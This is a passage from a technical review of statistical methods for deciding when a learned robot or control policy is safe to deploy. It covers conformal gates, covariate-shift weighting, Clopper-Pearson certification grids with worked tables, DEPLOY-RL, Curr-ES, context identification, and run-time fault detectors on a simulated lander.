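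Whether the resulting margins are reasonable depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the size of the largest set of points that the groups can split in every possible way. For balls, it is one more than the number of features. The margins are close to the best possible when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of held-out contexts in the smallest group, and they are useless when it exceeds about twice the total number of held-out contexts. This kind of guarantee is therefore much easier to base on known context than on what a robot sees. A context of three features gives a VC dimension of 4, whereas a camera image with thousands of pixels gives one in the thousands.

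Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, generalize groups to weighting functions. They start from the fact that a conditional guarantee for every context is equivalent to a marginal guarantee under every reweighting of the contexts. Reweighting by a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the guarantee for that group. Reweighting by a smooth bump centred on 3.7 m/s² gives a guarantee that depends mostly on nearby gravities. The engineers choose a finite list of such functions, and the method guarantees an error rate of at most δ under each one and under any non-negative weighted sum of them.

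To do this, Gibbs and colleagues replace the single number q with a function q(c), a weighted sum of the chosen functions. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of the average. The fit also includes the new context. Since the error for that context is unknown, the method tries possible values and keeps the returns consistent with the fitted margin. The guarantee holds for a finite sample because the method treats the new context exactly like the held-out ones.

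For groups, Gibbs and colleagues also limit how overcautious the method can be. If the errors vary continuously, coverage in a group exceeds 1 − δ by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share of contexts. With 20 groups, 9,999 held-out contexts and δ = 0.05, a group that contains a tenth of contexts has coverage between 95% and 97%. With 999 held-out contexts, the upper limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative, but the lower limit still holds.

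Adding more functions brings the guarantee closer to a guarantee for every context. But once there are more functions than held-out contexts, the regression can fit every error exactly and the method returns the entire number line. Gibbs and colleagues handle richer collections by penalizing complicated margins. The error rate may then exceed δ, and they show how to estimate the excess under a given reweighting.

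### When deployment differs from testing

So far we have assumed that the new context comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but the operator often knows that it won't. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the consequence with two groups. Suppose the regression makes small errors in weak gravity and large ones in strong gravity, and that weak gravity is more common in testing than in deployment. The held-out errors are then smaller on the whole than the errors in deployment, so q is too small.

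Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with weights. Let w(c) be the probability density of context c in deployment divided by its density in testing. Held-out context i gets the share

w(cᵢ) / [w(c₁) + … + w(cₙ) + w(c)],

and the new context c gets the remaining share, w(c) over the same total, with its unknown error counted as infinite. The new q is the smallest value for which the errors up to that value have a combined share of at least 1 − δ.

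The method was tested on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. Resampling made some feature values more common in the test data, and the target coverage was 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage without this shift but only 82.2% with it. Using the correct weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although results varied more between trials.

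The extra variation arises because a few heavily weighted contexts largely determine the estimate. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If engineers tested 100 gravities, half weak and half strong, and 90% of deployments will be in strong gravity, each weak-gravity test gets a weight of 0.2 and each strong-gravity test gets 1.8. The effective sample size is 100² / 164, or about 61.

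The operator cannot solve the problem of a single context by reweighting to put all of the deployment probability on the gravity in question. Suppose deployment covers a narrow band of gravities that contains 2% of the test distribution. Of 500 held-out contexts, about ten lie in the band and the others have a weight of 0. The new context then has 1/11, or 9%, of the total weight, so for δ = 0.05 no finite q reaches 95% and the gate refuses. About 950 held-out contexts would put the necessary 19 in the band, and the number grows without limit as the band narrows to a point.

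If the band contains no tested contexts, the new context has the entire share and the gate always refuses for lack of evidence. The other methods have the same limit. A group without held-out contexts has no finite q, and the reweightings of Gibbs and colleagues cannot give probability to contexts that had none in testing. The simple gate is more dangerous because it subtracts the same q everywhere. If its regression extrapolates a gentle slope from Martian gravity to Earth's, the gate may accept Earth with no valid guarantee, so it needs a separate check that the new context resembles the tested ones.

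Weighting also requires two conditions that may not hold. First, only the distribution of contexts may change, while the distribution of returns in each context must stay the same (*KMM-CP*, 2026). The racing simulator's physics update violated this condition because the same cars began to perform differently. Second, the operator must know the weights, but they are usually estimates. For that case, Lou and Luo's *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the actual risk. The bounds depend on the error in the weights and on how much the outcomes in each context have changed. An operator without deployment data would have to assume values for both.

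### Experiments with robots

The experiments closest to this gate predict failure from a robot's sensor observations instead of from a known context. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained failure predictors on a set of environments for a drone that navigates by camera and a robotic arm that grasps objects. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which Majumdar and colleagues also used to bound a robot's average cost, to bound the rates of missed failures and false alarms. The bounds closely matched the observed error rates, and predicting failures made the robots safer. The predictors take the history of sensor observations as input, so the robot has to start moving before they can be used. The same theory should apply to a predictor that takes the context as input, which an operator could consult before the robot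 starts.

Controlling both errors is not standard. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a warning score that it computes while the robot works. It sets the alarm level using only successful runs, so it guarantees that a new successful run triggers an alarm with probability at most δ. This limits false refusals but not missed failures, because a predictor that never raised an alarm would also meet the guarantee.

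A performance guarantee can also help detect that a robot has left its training distribution. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained policies with a guaranteed level of performance on the training distribution. If a policy performs worse than this in new environments, that is evidence that the environments come from a different distribution. The detector needed only a handful of trials and did not respond to changes that left performance unaffected.

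## Mapping a policy's safe operating region

A gate checks each context as it comes up. Engineers can also test a policy in advance across the whole range of contexts it might face and record where it performs acceptably. The operator then only has to check whether a new context lies inside the recorded region.

### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles already declare a region of this kind, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. The domain consists of the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function", such as the weather, location, time of day and type of road. In examples from ASAM, a standards association, a slow shuttle's domain may include urban areas with fixed routes, pedestrians and cyclists, while a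 motorway system's domain may include four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions only.

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Only a Level 5 system has an unlimited operational design domain, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. The concept has also entered regulation. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, notes that they emphasize defining the operational design domain.

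The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires developers who declare a domain to show that the vehicle drives safely in the declared conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show enough safety within the domain may have to narrow it.

An operational design domain is where a policy is declared to work, while its applicability region is where it actually works. An operator who trusts the declared domain will make false acceptances where it extends beyond the applicability region and false refusals where it leaves part of that region out. Designers of a conventional controller can choose the domain first and build for it. A neural network's limits emerge from training, and engineers can't identify them by inspecting the network, so they have to find them by testing.

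### Certifying a grid of conditions

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer could map the domain of a policy that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. In its example, a telecoms operator buys antenna-control software from several vendors. The operator can send the policy observations and receive actions, but cannot inspect the policy's neural network or its training. It therefore chooses a grid of conditions, runs the policy many times at each point, and accepts only those where an upper bound on the failure probability is within the operator's limit.

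An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if it accumulates more than 100 units of safety cost. Measuring safety alone can be misleading. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot exceeded the safety limit in 97.5% of normal episodes, but never did so once GS and colleagues added noise to its sensors. With the noise, the policy failed at its task in about 86% of episodes, which probably ended most of them before much cost could build up.

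GS and colleagues used three simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium library: SafetyAnt, which has four legs, and SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, which navigate to a goal. They trained one policy for each robot with each of four methods, two of which penalize safety costs during training. They then ran 10,000 episodes at each grid point and required 90% confidence that the failure probability was at most 5%. Only two of the twelve policies passed under normal conditions.

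### The Clopper-Pearson bound and the number of tests

Suppose a policy fails in k of N independent episodes. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of N. The true failure probability exceeds this bound in at most a fraction δ of repeated experiments. The result holds for any N, unlike the common normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are very rare or very frequent. The earlier figures for 300 verification environments come from the same calculation.

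Testing many grid points, like testing many candidate policies, makes a wrong pass more likely. If nine independent bounds each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. An operator who picks the points that passed will tend to pick the errors. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so each of the nine points is allowed a 1.1% chance of error instead of 10%. The chance of any error on the map is then at most 10%.

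This correction changed the outcome for one SafetyCar policy, which failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes (4.6%) under normal conditions. GS and colleagues rejected it because its corrected bound was 5.1%. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. A buyer who had always intended to use the policy only under normal conditions could have run that single test without the correction and accepted the policy, but one who wanted to choose a condition from the finished map needed the stricter bound.

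The table shows results for the same policy under other conditions. The noise levels are fractions of the range of each sensor or action.

| Condition | Observed failures | Corrected bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.60% | 5.10% | rejected |
| Action noise, 0.10 | 4.35% | 4.84% | accepted |
| Sensor noise, 0.05 | 74.1% | 75.1% | rejected |
| Nine combinations of mass and friction | 4.59% to 5.25% | 5.09% to 5.78% | all rejected |
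| Physics randomized, level 0.25 | 4.31% | 4.82% | accepted |
| Physics randomized, level 0.50 | 5.25% | 5.81% | rejected |
| Actions delayed by 5 steps | 4.20% | 4.70% | accepted |
| Mild change of layout | 18.9% | 19.9% | rejected |

### Reading the map

Random variation probably explains why the policy appeared to work with action noise but not without it. The standard error of each failure rate is about 0.2 percentage points, and when GS and colleagues tested normal conditions again in two other sets of experiments, they got failure rates of 4.81% and 4.59%. When the true rate is this close to the limit, the verdict depends partly on chance, even with 10,000 episodes.

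The mass and friction tests varied each property from 75% to 125% of its default. The policy failed all nine tests, but its observed failure rate was below 5% in all except the test with the lightest car and the least friction, where it was 5.25%. Even without the correction, a lower confidence bound for that combination would be just under 5%, so these tests did not show that the policy was inapplicable anywhere on the mass and friction grid. Under sensor noise of 0.05, by contrast, a lower bound would be far above 5%.

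The randomized-physics tests use new physical parameters for every episode, so the bound applies to the failure probability averaged over those parameters. An operator who knows the car's mass and friction learns more from the mass and friction tests, which use a fixed grid.

The policy passed seven of the twelve delay tests in GS and colleagues' appendix, although their main text describes it as unreliable under delays. It passed all six tests with delays of two or five steps and failed all three with no delay. Averaged over three levels of action noise, the failure rate fell from about 4.7% with no delay to 4.1% with a five-step delay. This difference is probably real, since it is about three standard errors. The delayed car also earned less reward, about 19 per episode instead of 23, which suggests it made less progress and met fewer hazards. A buyer who requires a minimum reward might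 therefore prefer the undelayed car.

In the layout tests, the policy also unexpectedly failed more often with mild changes to its surroundings (18.9% of episodes) than with hard ones (15.8%). A policy trained without safety penalties showed the same pattern, failing in 91% of episodes with mild changes and 68% with hard ones. The layout and delay results contradict the assumption that performance only worsens as the change gets larger, which would have let engineers skip most of their tests.

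The map also depends on the safety limit. In one set of nine noise conditions, the SafetyCar policy's average bound was 46% with a safety budget of 25, about 5% with a budget of 100, and 2% with a budget of 250. The policy was trained to keep its average cost to 25, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping the cost of almost every episode below 25.

### Why the reward bounds reveal so little

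GS and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the average reward at each grid point. Under normal conditions, the SafetyCar policy's average reward was 23.35, but the lower bound was −276.64. An operator learns almost nothing from a bound this loose, even though it was computed from 10,000 episodes.

The reason is that they use Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the range of possible rewards. With nine tests and 10,000 episodes, the margin is

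range × √[ln(90) / 20,000],

or 1.5% of the range. A margin of 300 implies a range of 20,000, which is enormous compared with an average reward of 23. Reducing the margin to 1 would take 90,000 times as many episodes, or 900 million. For the best SafetyAnt policy, the same margin did little harm, because it lowered an average of 2,863 to a bound of 2,563.

A narrower range would help if the engineers could prove that rewards always stay within it. They could also choose a minimum acceptable reward for an episode and count how many episodes fall below it. The Clopper-Pearson bound works for this count whatever the range of rewards, but it bounds the probability of a poor episode rather than the average reward.

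### The space between the grid points

Each test certifies the policy only at the grid point tested. The best SafetyAnt policy failed in 0.8% of episodes with no sensor noise and in 92% with noise of 0.05, the next level on the grid. The failure rate could have crossed 5% anywhere between those levels. Marking the map as safe halfway to the next point would approve noise levels above zero and up to 0.025, which GS and colleagues did not test in that experiment.

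Certifying two neighbouring points does not guarantee that the policy is safe between them either. That would require a limit on how fast the failure probability can change, which depends on the same constants as the certified radius.

Alternatively, engineers can divide the range into cells and, for each episode, draw a fresh context from the cell being tested. This leaves no gaps on the map, but the bound covers only the average failure probability across the cell. With a 5% limit, the policy could fail every time in up to 5% of a cell that passed.

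### What a full map costs

Suppose the policy never fails during testing. The Clopper-Pearson bound then reduces to the scenario formula, 1 − δ^(1/N), and certifying a 5% limit takes

N = ln(1/δ) / −ln(0.95)

episodes, rounded up. For one cell at 90% confidence, that is 45 episodes. With more cells, the Bonferroni correction reduces δ for each of them.

| Map | Cells | Episodes per cell | Total episodes |
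|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| One feature, 20 bins | 20 | 104 | 2,080 |
| Three features, 10 bins each | 1,000 | 180 | 180,000 |
| Five features, 10 bins each | 100,000 | 270 | 27 million |

With the correction, going from one cell to 100,000 multiplies the episodes needed per cell by only six. Most of the increase in total episodes comes from the number of cells, which grows tenfold with each added feature.

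These figures are minimums, because a good policy can still fail occasionally. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has only a 12% chance of completing all 2,080 episodes of the 20-cell map without a failure. Allowing for failures takes more episodes. GS and colleagues calculate that a single cell needs 77 episodes if the policy fails once, 306 if it fails ten times, and 2,275 if it fails 100 times.

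They suggest starting with a small number of episodes and adding more only while certification remains feasible. This saves effort, but the ordinary bound assumes the engineers fixed N in advance. Suppose the engineers accept a policy if it has no failures in 45 episodes, and otherwise continue to 77 and accept it if it has failed only once. A policy with a true failure probability of 5% has a 9.9% chance of passing the first check, but a 14.5% chance of passing one of the two. A third check at 105 episodes, allowing two failures, raises this to 17.6%. The engineers would have to divide δ among the planned checks, just as they divide it among cells.

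### Concentrating tests near the boundary

A uniform grid uses many episodes on conditions where the policy obviously works or fails. In DEPLOY-RL, Jang and colleagues instead search for the boundary between the two. They apply the method to policies for industrial plants, where conditions include sensor noise, control delays and gradual drift.

They start by giving each run a score f(x), where x is the set of conditions. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the rate of safety violations, the severity of the worst outcomes, and the time the plant takes to recover. A score below h = 0.8 counts as a failure. After 50 initial runs, a Gaussian process predicts the score in every untested condition, giving a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The next test goes to the condition with the highest value of

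a(x) = −|μ(x) − h| + βσ(x) + γw(x).

The first term favours conditions where the predicted score is close to the failure threshold. The second favours conditions where the prediction is uncertain, with β = 2. In the third, w(x) measures how common a condition is in the deployment contract, which is the distribution of conditions that the user expects the policy to handle. The simulator tests the chosen condition, the Gaussian process updates its predictions, and the search repeats for up to 200 runs.

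For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and the values below are scaled. Condition A has a predicted score of 0.78, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a weight of 1, so a = −0.02 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.68. Condition B has a predicted score of 0.95, an uncertainty of 0.05 and the same weight, so a = −0.15 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.45. The search tests A first. If A were rare in deployment, with a weight of 0.1, its value would fall to 0.23 and the search would test B first.

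As the search proceeds, γ rises from 0.5 towards 2, and the third term can outweigh the others. After scaling, the first term varies by at most 1 and the second by at most 2, but the third can vary by 10. Near the end, the search always ranks one condition above another if its weight is higher by more than about 1.5, even if the result at the higher-weight condition is already clear. The third term still helped in the experiments, where removing it raised the share of deployed policies that were unsafe from 4.4% to 8.2%.

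The search also assumes, through its Gaussian process, that nearby conditions have similar scores, so it can miss a narrow failure region or smooth out a sudden drop like the one in SafetyAnt. Jang and colleagues expect the method to handle about five to ten features. With ten bins per feature, a grid over just five features already has 100,000 cells.

### Deploy, No-Deploy or Abstain

DEPLOY-RL then condenses the search results into a few summary figures, such as how much of the boundary the search covered. A neural network uses these figures to predict a risk p̂ for the whole policy. Jang and colleagues calibrate the prediction on about 500 other policies. They run each one in fresh conditions from the deployment contract and set its label y to 1 if it fails in more than ε = 5% of them, and to 0 otherwise.

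The conformal step measures how badly the network underestimated the risk of each calibration policy:

s = max(0, y − p̂).

With 500 policies and α = 0.1, q is the 451st smallest of these errors. The decision for a new policy is

- Deploy if p̂ + q ≤ ε
- No-Deploy if p̂ > ε
- Abstain otherwise, and use a conventional controller.

This rule's behavior changes abruptly with the number of unsafe calibration policies whose risk the network underestimates. The error s is 0 for every safe policy and 1 − p̂ for every unsafe one. If the network gives at least 50 unsafe calibration policies a risk below 0.95, q exceeds 0.05 and the rule never deploys a policy. With 49 or fewer such policies, q is at most 0.05, and the rule abstains only when p̂ falls in a band of width q just below 0.05. If q is 0, it never abstains.

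Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. "Coverage" in the table is the share of policies that got a definite verdict (Deploy or No-Deploy). The alternatives are three gates, one built on an ensemble of neural networks, one on a search for failures, and one on a standard boundary search without the contract term.

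| Method | Unsafe share of deployed policies | Coverage | Unsafe share at 85% coverage | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Failure search | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Standard boundary search | not reported | not reported | 7.2% | 185 |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |

DEPLOY-RL needed about half as many runs as the first two alternatives, but only 18% fewer than the standard boundary search. Most of the savings therefore come from searching for the boundary, and a smaller part comes from the contract term. The unsafe share was 3.7% for the paper mill and 5.1% for the chemical plant.

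### A verdict on the policy, not the context

The final verdict is marginal, meaning that it judges the policy's overall performance across the deployment contract. If the longest control delays make up 4% of the contract, a policy that fails under all of them and nowhere else is correctly labelled safe. However, an operator who knows that today's delay is one of the longest should not use it.

The Gaussian process predicts a score for each condition, which is the information this operator needs. DEPLOY-RL reduces those predictions to summary figures and bases its verdict on them. An operator could instead use μ(x) as the return predictor in a conformal gate for contexts. The engineers would have to calibrate that gate on conditions drawn from the deployment contract, because the search deliberately oversamples borderline cases.

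The theorem behind DEPLOY-RL limits the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe to α, which is 10% in the experiments. As with the gate for contexts, the unsafe share of deployed policies can still exceed 10%, so the theorem does not guarantee the 4.4% figure. The 88.6% coverage cannot be used as the acceptance rate in the earlier formula because it also includes policies that got a No-Deploy.

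"Unsafe" in the theorem also refers to the label, which comes from a finite number of test conditions. With 500 conditions, a policy whose true failure rate is 6% has about a one in five chance of failing in 25 or fewer and being labeled safe.

### Are the policies exchangeable?

The theorem assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, as if all had come from the same random source. Jang and colleagues trained the calibration policies in 18 configurations, which differed in settings such as learning rate and network size, with 28 random seeds each. They describe this as a practical approximation to an exchangeable pool.

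It is a reasonable approximation for a new policy that comes from one of the 18 configurations, chosen at random, with a fresh seed. But suppose one configuration always produces unsafe policies that the network classifies as safe. It contributes 28 policies to the calibration set, too few to raise q above 0.05. The rate of unsafe deployments averaged over all 18 configurations is 1/18, or 5.6%, which satisfies the theorem, but an engineer who uses the bad configuration will get an unsafe deployment every time.

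This is the same gap between a marginal and a conditional guarantee, with configurations in place of contexts. The engineer knows which configuration produced the policy, just as the operator knows the gravity. For a policy from a 19th configuration, the 500 calibration policies provide evidence from only 18 others, which Jang and colleagues chose rather than drew at random.

Teams also rarely deploy a policy chosen at random. They adjust the settings, train several candidates and pick the one that looks best, and each of these choices makes the deployed policy less like the calibration policies. The experiments did not test this kind of selection, but they did test what happens when other assumptions fail. When Jang and colleagues transferred the method between the two plants, the unsafe share rose to 12–15%. A 30% mismatch between the deployment contract and actual conditions raised it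 to 19.4%, though regular recalibration reduced that to 9.2%.

### Enlarging the region during training

Both methods map a policy after it has been trained, so if the map is disappointing, engineers have to return to training. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) combines training and mapping. Its method, Curr-ES, extends SMC-ES, which trains and verifies a policy on randomly drawn scenarios.

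Curr-ES starts with a small region where a simple linear controller is provably stable if an approximate model of the robot is correct. It trains a neural policy on scenarios from that region, then draws new scenarios to look for failures. It adds any failures to the training set and resumes training. Once a policy passes verification, the method expands the region along one axis and repeats the process. If it can't find a policy that passes, it returns to the last verified policy, stops expanding along that axis and tries the next. The process ends when the region can't grow along any axis.

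The verification standard is 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios violate the safety limits or fall short of a minimum reward. Meeting this standard requires 459 scenarios without a failure, according to the Clopper-Pearson formula. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original for Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, and 224.04 times as large for a simulated quadrotor drone.

The two results are more similar than they look. Cartpole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, so the same stretch along every axis increases the volume of the quadrotor's region far more. If the figures are volume ratios, both correspond to an average stretch of about 57% per axis, since 1.57⁴ is about 6.1 and 1.57¹² is about 224.

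A certificate over a much larger region can also miss failures in the original one. Because the quadrotor's original region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, a policy that failed everywhere in the original region could still satisfy a 1% failure limit over the enlarged region. Curcio and colleagues avoid this problem by also verifying the final policies in the original region, where they found no violations. Anyone who enlarges a region this way should likewise retest its important parts separately.

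Policies from conventional training did worse in both regions. The best of the four alternatives violated the Cartpole safety limits in 2.6% of scenarios in the original region and 7.1% in the enlarged one. For the quadrotor, the lowest violation rates were 5.3% and 15.0%.

Curcio and colleagues also tested their policies on a real cart and drone, using a powerful fan as a disturbance. A policy trained with noise in its observations and actions tracked the drone's route most accurately, while the original linear controller failed in the fan's wind. The neural policies from the first stage of training performed worse than the final ones. The first-stage policy trained without noise could not stabilize the real pole, and neither first-stage drone policy completed its route in a detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for successful deployment.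 But the final policies had also trained for longer on harder scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region's size.

The certificate also isn't corrected for repeated attempts, although the method retrains and tests until a policy passes. With twenty attempts on inadequate policies, the chance that at least one wrongly passes could reach 18%. A Bonferroni correction for twenty attempts would require each verification to run 757 scenarios without a failure, instead of 459.

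Curr-ES verifies a region of starting states, such as the cart's position and the pole's angle, not contexts such as mass or gravity. An operator can use this region to decide where a policy may start, but not whether it will work with a heavier pole. The same procedure could in principle enlarge a range of masses or gravities if it also sampled each scenario's physical parameters from the region under test. This would take substantial computing power. Even with fixed physical parameters, training without added noise took about 2.5 hours for Cartpole and 14 hours for the quadrotor on 1,000 processor cores.

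## When the context is mismeasured, incomplete or changing

An operator must supply a context before using a gate or a map. The methods so far assume that this context is accurate, includes every feature that matters, and stays the same while the policy runs. The table shows four ways these assumptions can fail for a delivery robot.

| Problem | Example | What a check made only before deployment can catch |
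|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A scale reads 2.0 kg for a 2.2 kg parcel | Most errors, if the engineers know how accurate the scale is |
| Missing feature | The description includes the parcel's weight but not the wind | Nothing, unless the check includes a trial run in the new environment |
| Change during operation | The robot leaves the pavement and crosses grass | Changes that the engineers expected and tested |
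| False report | A customer understates the parcel's weight | Only what the operator verifies independently |

### Accepting a policy when the context is uncertain

An operator who knows how accurate a measurement is can use it to work out a set of plausible contexts. The conservative rule is to accept the policy only if it passes the gate in all of them.

Suppose the set contains the true context with probability at least 1 − α, and the gate's lower bound exceeds the policy's true return with probability at most δ. A false acceptance then requires one of two errors. Either the set misses the true context, or it contains the true context and the lower bound there is too high. The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

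Pr(accept and fail) ≤ α + δ.

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 6%, even if the two errors tend to occur together. The engineers don't need a Bonferroni correction for the number of contexts in the set, because only the bound for the true context has to be right.

Suppose the scale's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. For a reading of 2.0 kg and α = 0.01, the plausible weights run from 1.74 to 2.26 kg. If the gate accepts weights only up to 2.2 kg, the operator must withhold the policy. A scale twice as precise would narrow the range to 1.87–2.13 kg, and the policy would pass. Raising α to 0.05 would also let it pass, but the limit on false acceptances would rise from 6% to 10%.

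Ruling the policy out requires an upper bound below the threshold in every plausible context. If the policy passes in some plausible contexts and fails in others, the operator needs a better measurement.

A context-conditioned policy receives the scale's reading rather than the true weight, so it may act as though the parcel weighs 2.0 kg when it actually weighs 2.2 kg. The engineers therefore have to test the policy by keeping its input at 2.0 kg while they vary the actual weight.

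Engineers can avoid adding the two errors by calibrating a conformal gate on readings instead of true weights. If the same scale weighed the parcel in every held-out test, each test gives a reading-return pair. A new pair from the same source is exchangeable with the old ones, so the total error stays at δ. The same argument covers missing features if they vary in deployment as they did in testing. A gate calibrated on calm and windy days has a valid average guarantee even without wind-speed data, but it can't warn the operator about a windy day.

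These calculations don't protect against false reports. A scale's error distribution describes accidental errors, but a customer who knows the gate's limit can deliberately report 2.0 kg for a 3 kg parcel. The operator then has to either weigh the parcel or treat every weight as plausible unless independent evidence rules it out.

### Identifying the context by experiment

When no instrument measures the context directly, the operator can sometimes infer it from how the system moves. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, did this with a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. They attached one of two weights, or none, to the pole. The learning system was given only a photograph of the weight and had to improve its balancing controller without dropping the pole.

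A classifier first estimates the probability of each context from the photograph, along with a limit on the error in that estimate. If the estimate minus the limit exceeds a chosen value, p_safe, the system accepts that context. Otherwise, it runs an experiment in which a controller known to be safe in every context balances the pole while adding a small oscillation. The system then compares the resulting motion with recordings from known contexts.

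The comparison uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within the new recording) + (average similarity within the stored recording) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If both recordings come from the same context, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each recording but 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4. Consecutive measurements of a moving pole are strongly correlated, so Baumann and Schön kept only every fiftieth. If no stored recording is close enough, the system treats the context as new.

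They prove that each learning experiment is safe with probability at least

(1 − δ_safe) × p_safe × (1 − δ_class) × (1 − δ_MMD),

where the three δ terms are the error probabilities of the safe learning algorithm, the classifier's error limit and the identification by motion. With p_safe = 0.8 and each δ at 0.01, this is about 78%. After an identification experiment only the first and last factors apply, which gives 98%. Trusting the photograph is therefore much riskier on paper, because p_safe allows up to a 20% chance of the wrong context. The conservative rule would keep the other plausible weights in the set and require a controller that works for all of them.

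The pole never dropped in the hardware experiments, and every identification experiment found the correct weight. In a simulated version with p_safe = 0.8, the system never failed in 1,000 rounds, while the same learning algorithm without context information failed 55 times. Running an identification experiment every round doubled the total time, and the classifier saved some of that time.

The hardware results are better than the theory guarantees. Baumann and Schön used 2,500 measurements per recording, but they calculate that they would need about 350,000 to guarantee that the weight with the smaller effect can be distinguished from no weight.

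That weight changes the pendulum's motion too little for a short recording to give a certain answer. At the simulated pendulum's 200 measurements per second, the longer recording would last about half an hour instead of 12.5 seconds.

The method also needs one controller that is safe in every context, although Baumann and Schön point out that this controller can perform very poorly. For a mobile robot, it could be a controller that barely moves the robot, but a lander has no equivalent because it keeps falling while it collects data.

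### Contexts that change within an episode

If the context can change, it has to be identified more than once. Biedenkapp gives the example of a robot that leaves a paved footpath to let a pedestrian pass. Friction changes abruptly at the edge of the grass, then stays about the same until the robot returns. Other features, such as battery charge, change gradually because of what the robot does.

An operator who expects the surface to change can require the policy to pass a test on each surface, but these tests don't cover the move from one to the other. A robot that walks fast on pavement and slowly on grass may pass both tests, yet fall when it reaches the grass at its pavement speed. A test held entirely on grass would miss this because the robot would never be moving that fast. Engineers can test for such falls by treating the whole schedule of surfaces as the context and running the policy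 on a sample of schedules.

Battery charge needs different treatment because two policies that start with the same charge will drain it at different rates. The operator can supply the starting charge as context, and the test simulates how the policy drains it.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Once the policy is running, its data can reveal unexpected changes. A run-time check predicts the next state from the current state and action, compares the prediction with the actual next state, and raises an alarm if the error is too large.

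For a lander whose sensors take 50 readings a second, lunar gravity should change the vertical speed by 0.032 m/s between readings when the engines are off. If the change is consistently 0.074 m/s, either the gravity is 3.7 m/s² or something else is pulling the craft down. When the predictor takes the stated context as an input, a persistent error can therefore reveal a bad measurement or a false report as well as a missing feature, but it doesn't show which of these caused the error.

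One such detector, PEDM, trains several neural networks on normal operation. Each network generates possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest of them. Using the nearest one avoids alarms when several different outcomes are normal.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on the simulated lander. It ran 20 episodes of 500 steps for each of nine kinds of fault, and introduced the fault a third of the way through each episode. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen detector score from after the fault is higher than one from a normal run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each fault, the table gives results for the detector with the highest AUROC, and the last column gives the shortest delay of any detector.

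| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Engine repeats an old command | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 | 32 |
| Sudden change in dynamics | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 | 27 |
| Gradual change in dynamics | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 | 81 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 | 73 |
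| Dynamics change only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 | 146 |

The false-alarm column gives the share of normal time steps that score above a threshold set to catch 95% of the steps after the fault. The delays use each detector's own threshold, which is set from normal data alone. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so the best detector for the last fault never raised an alarm.

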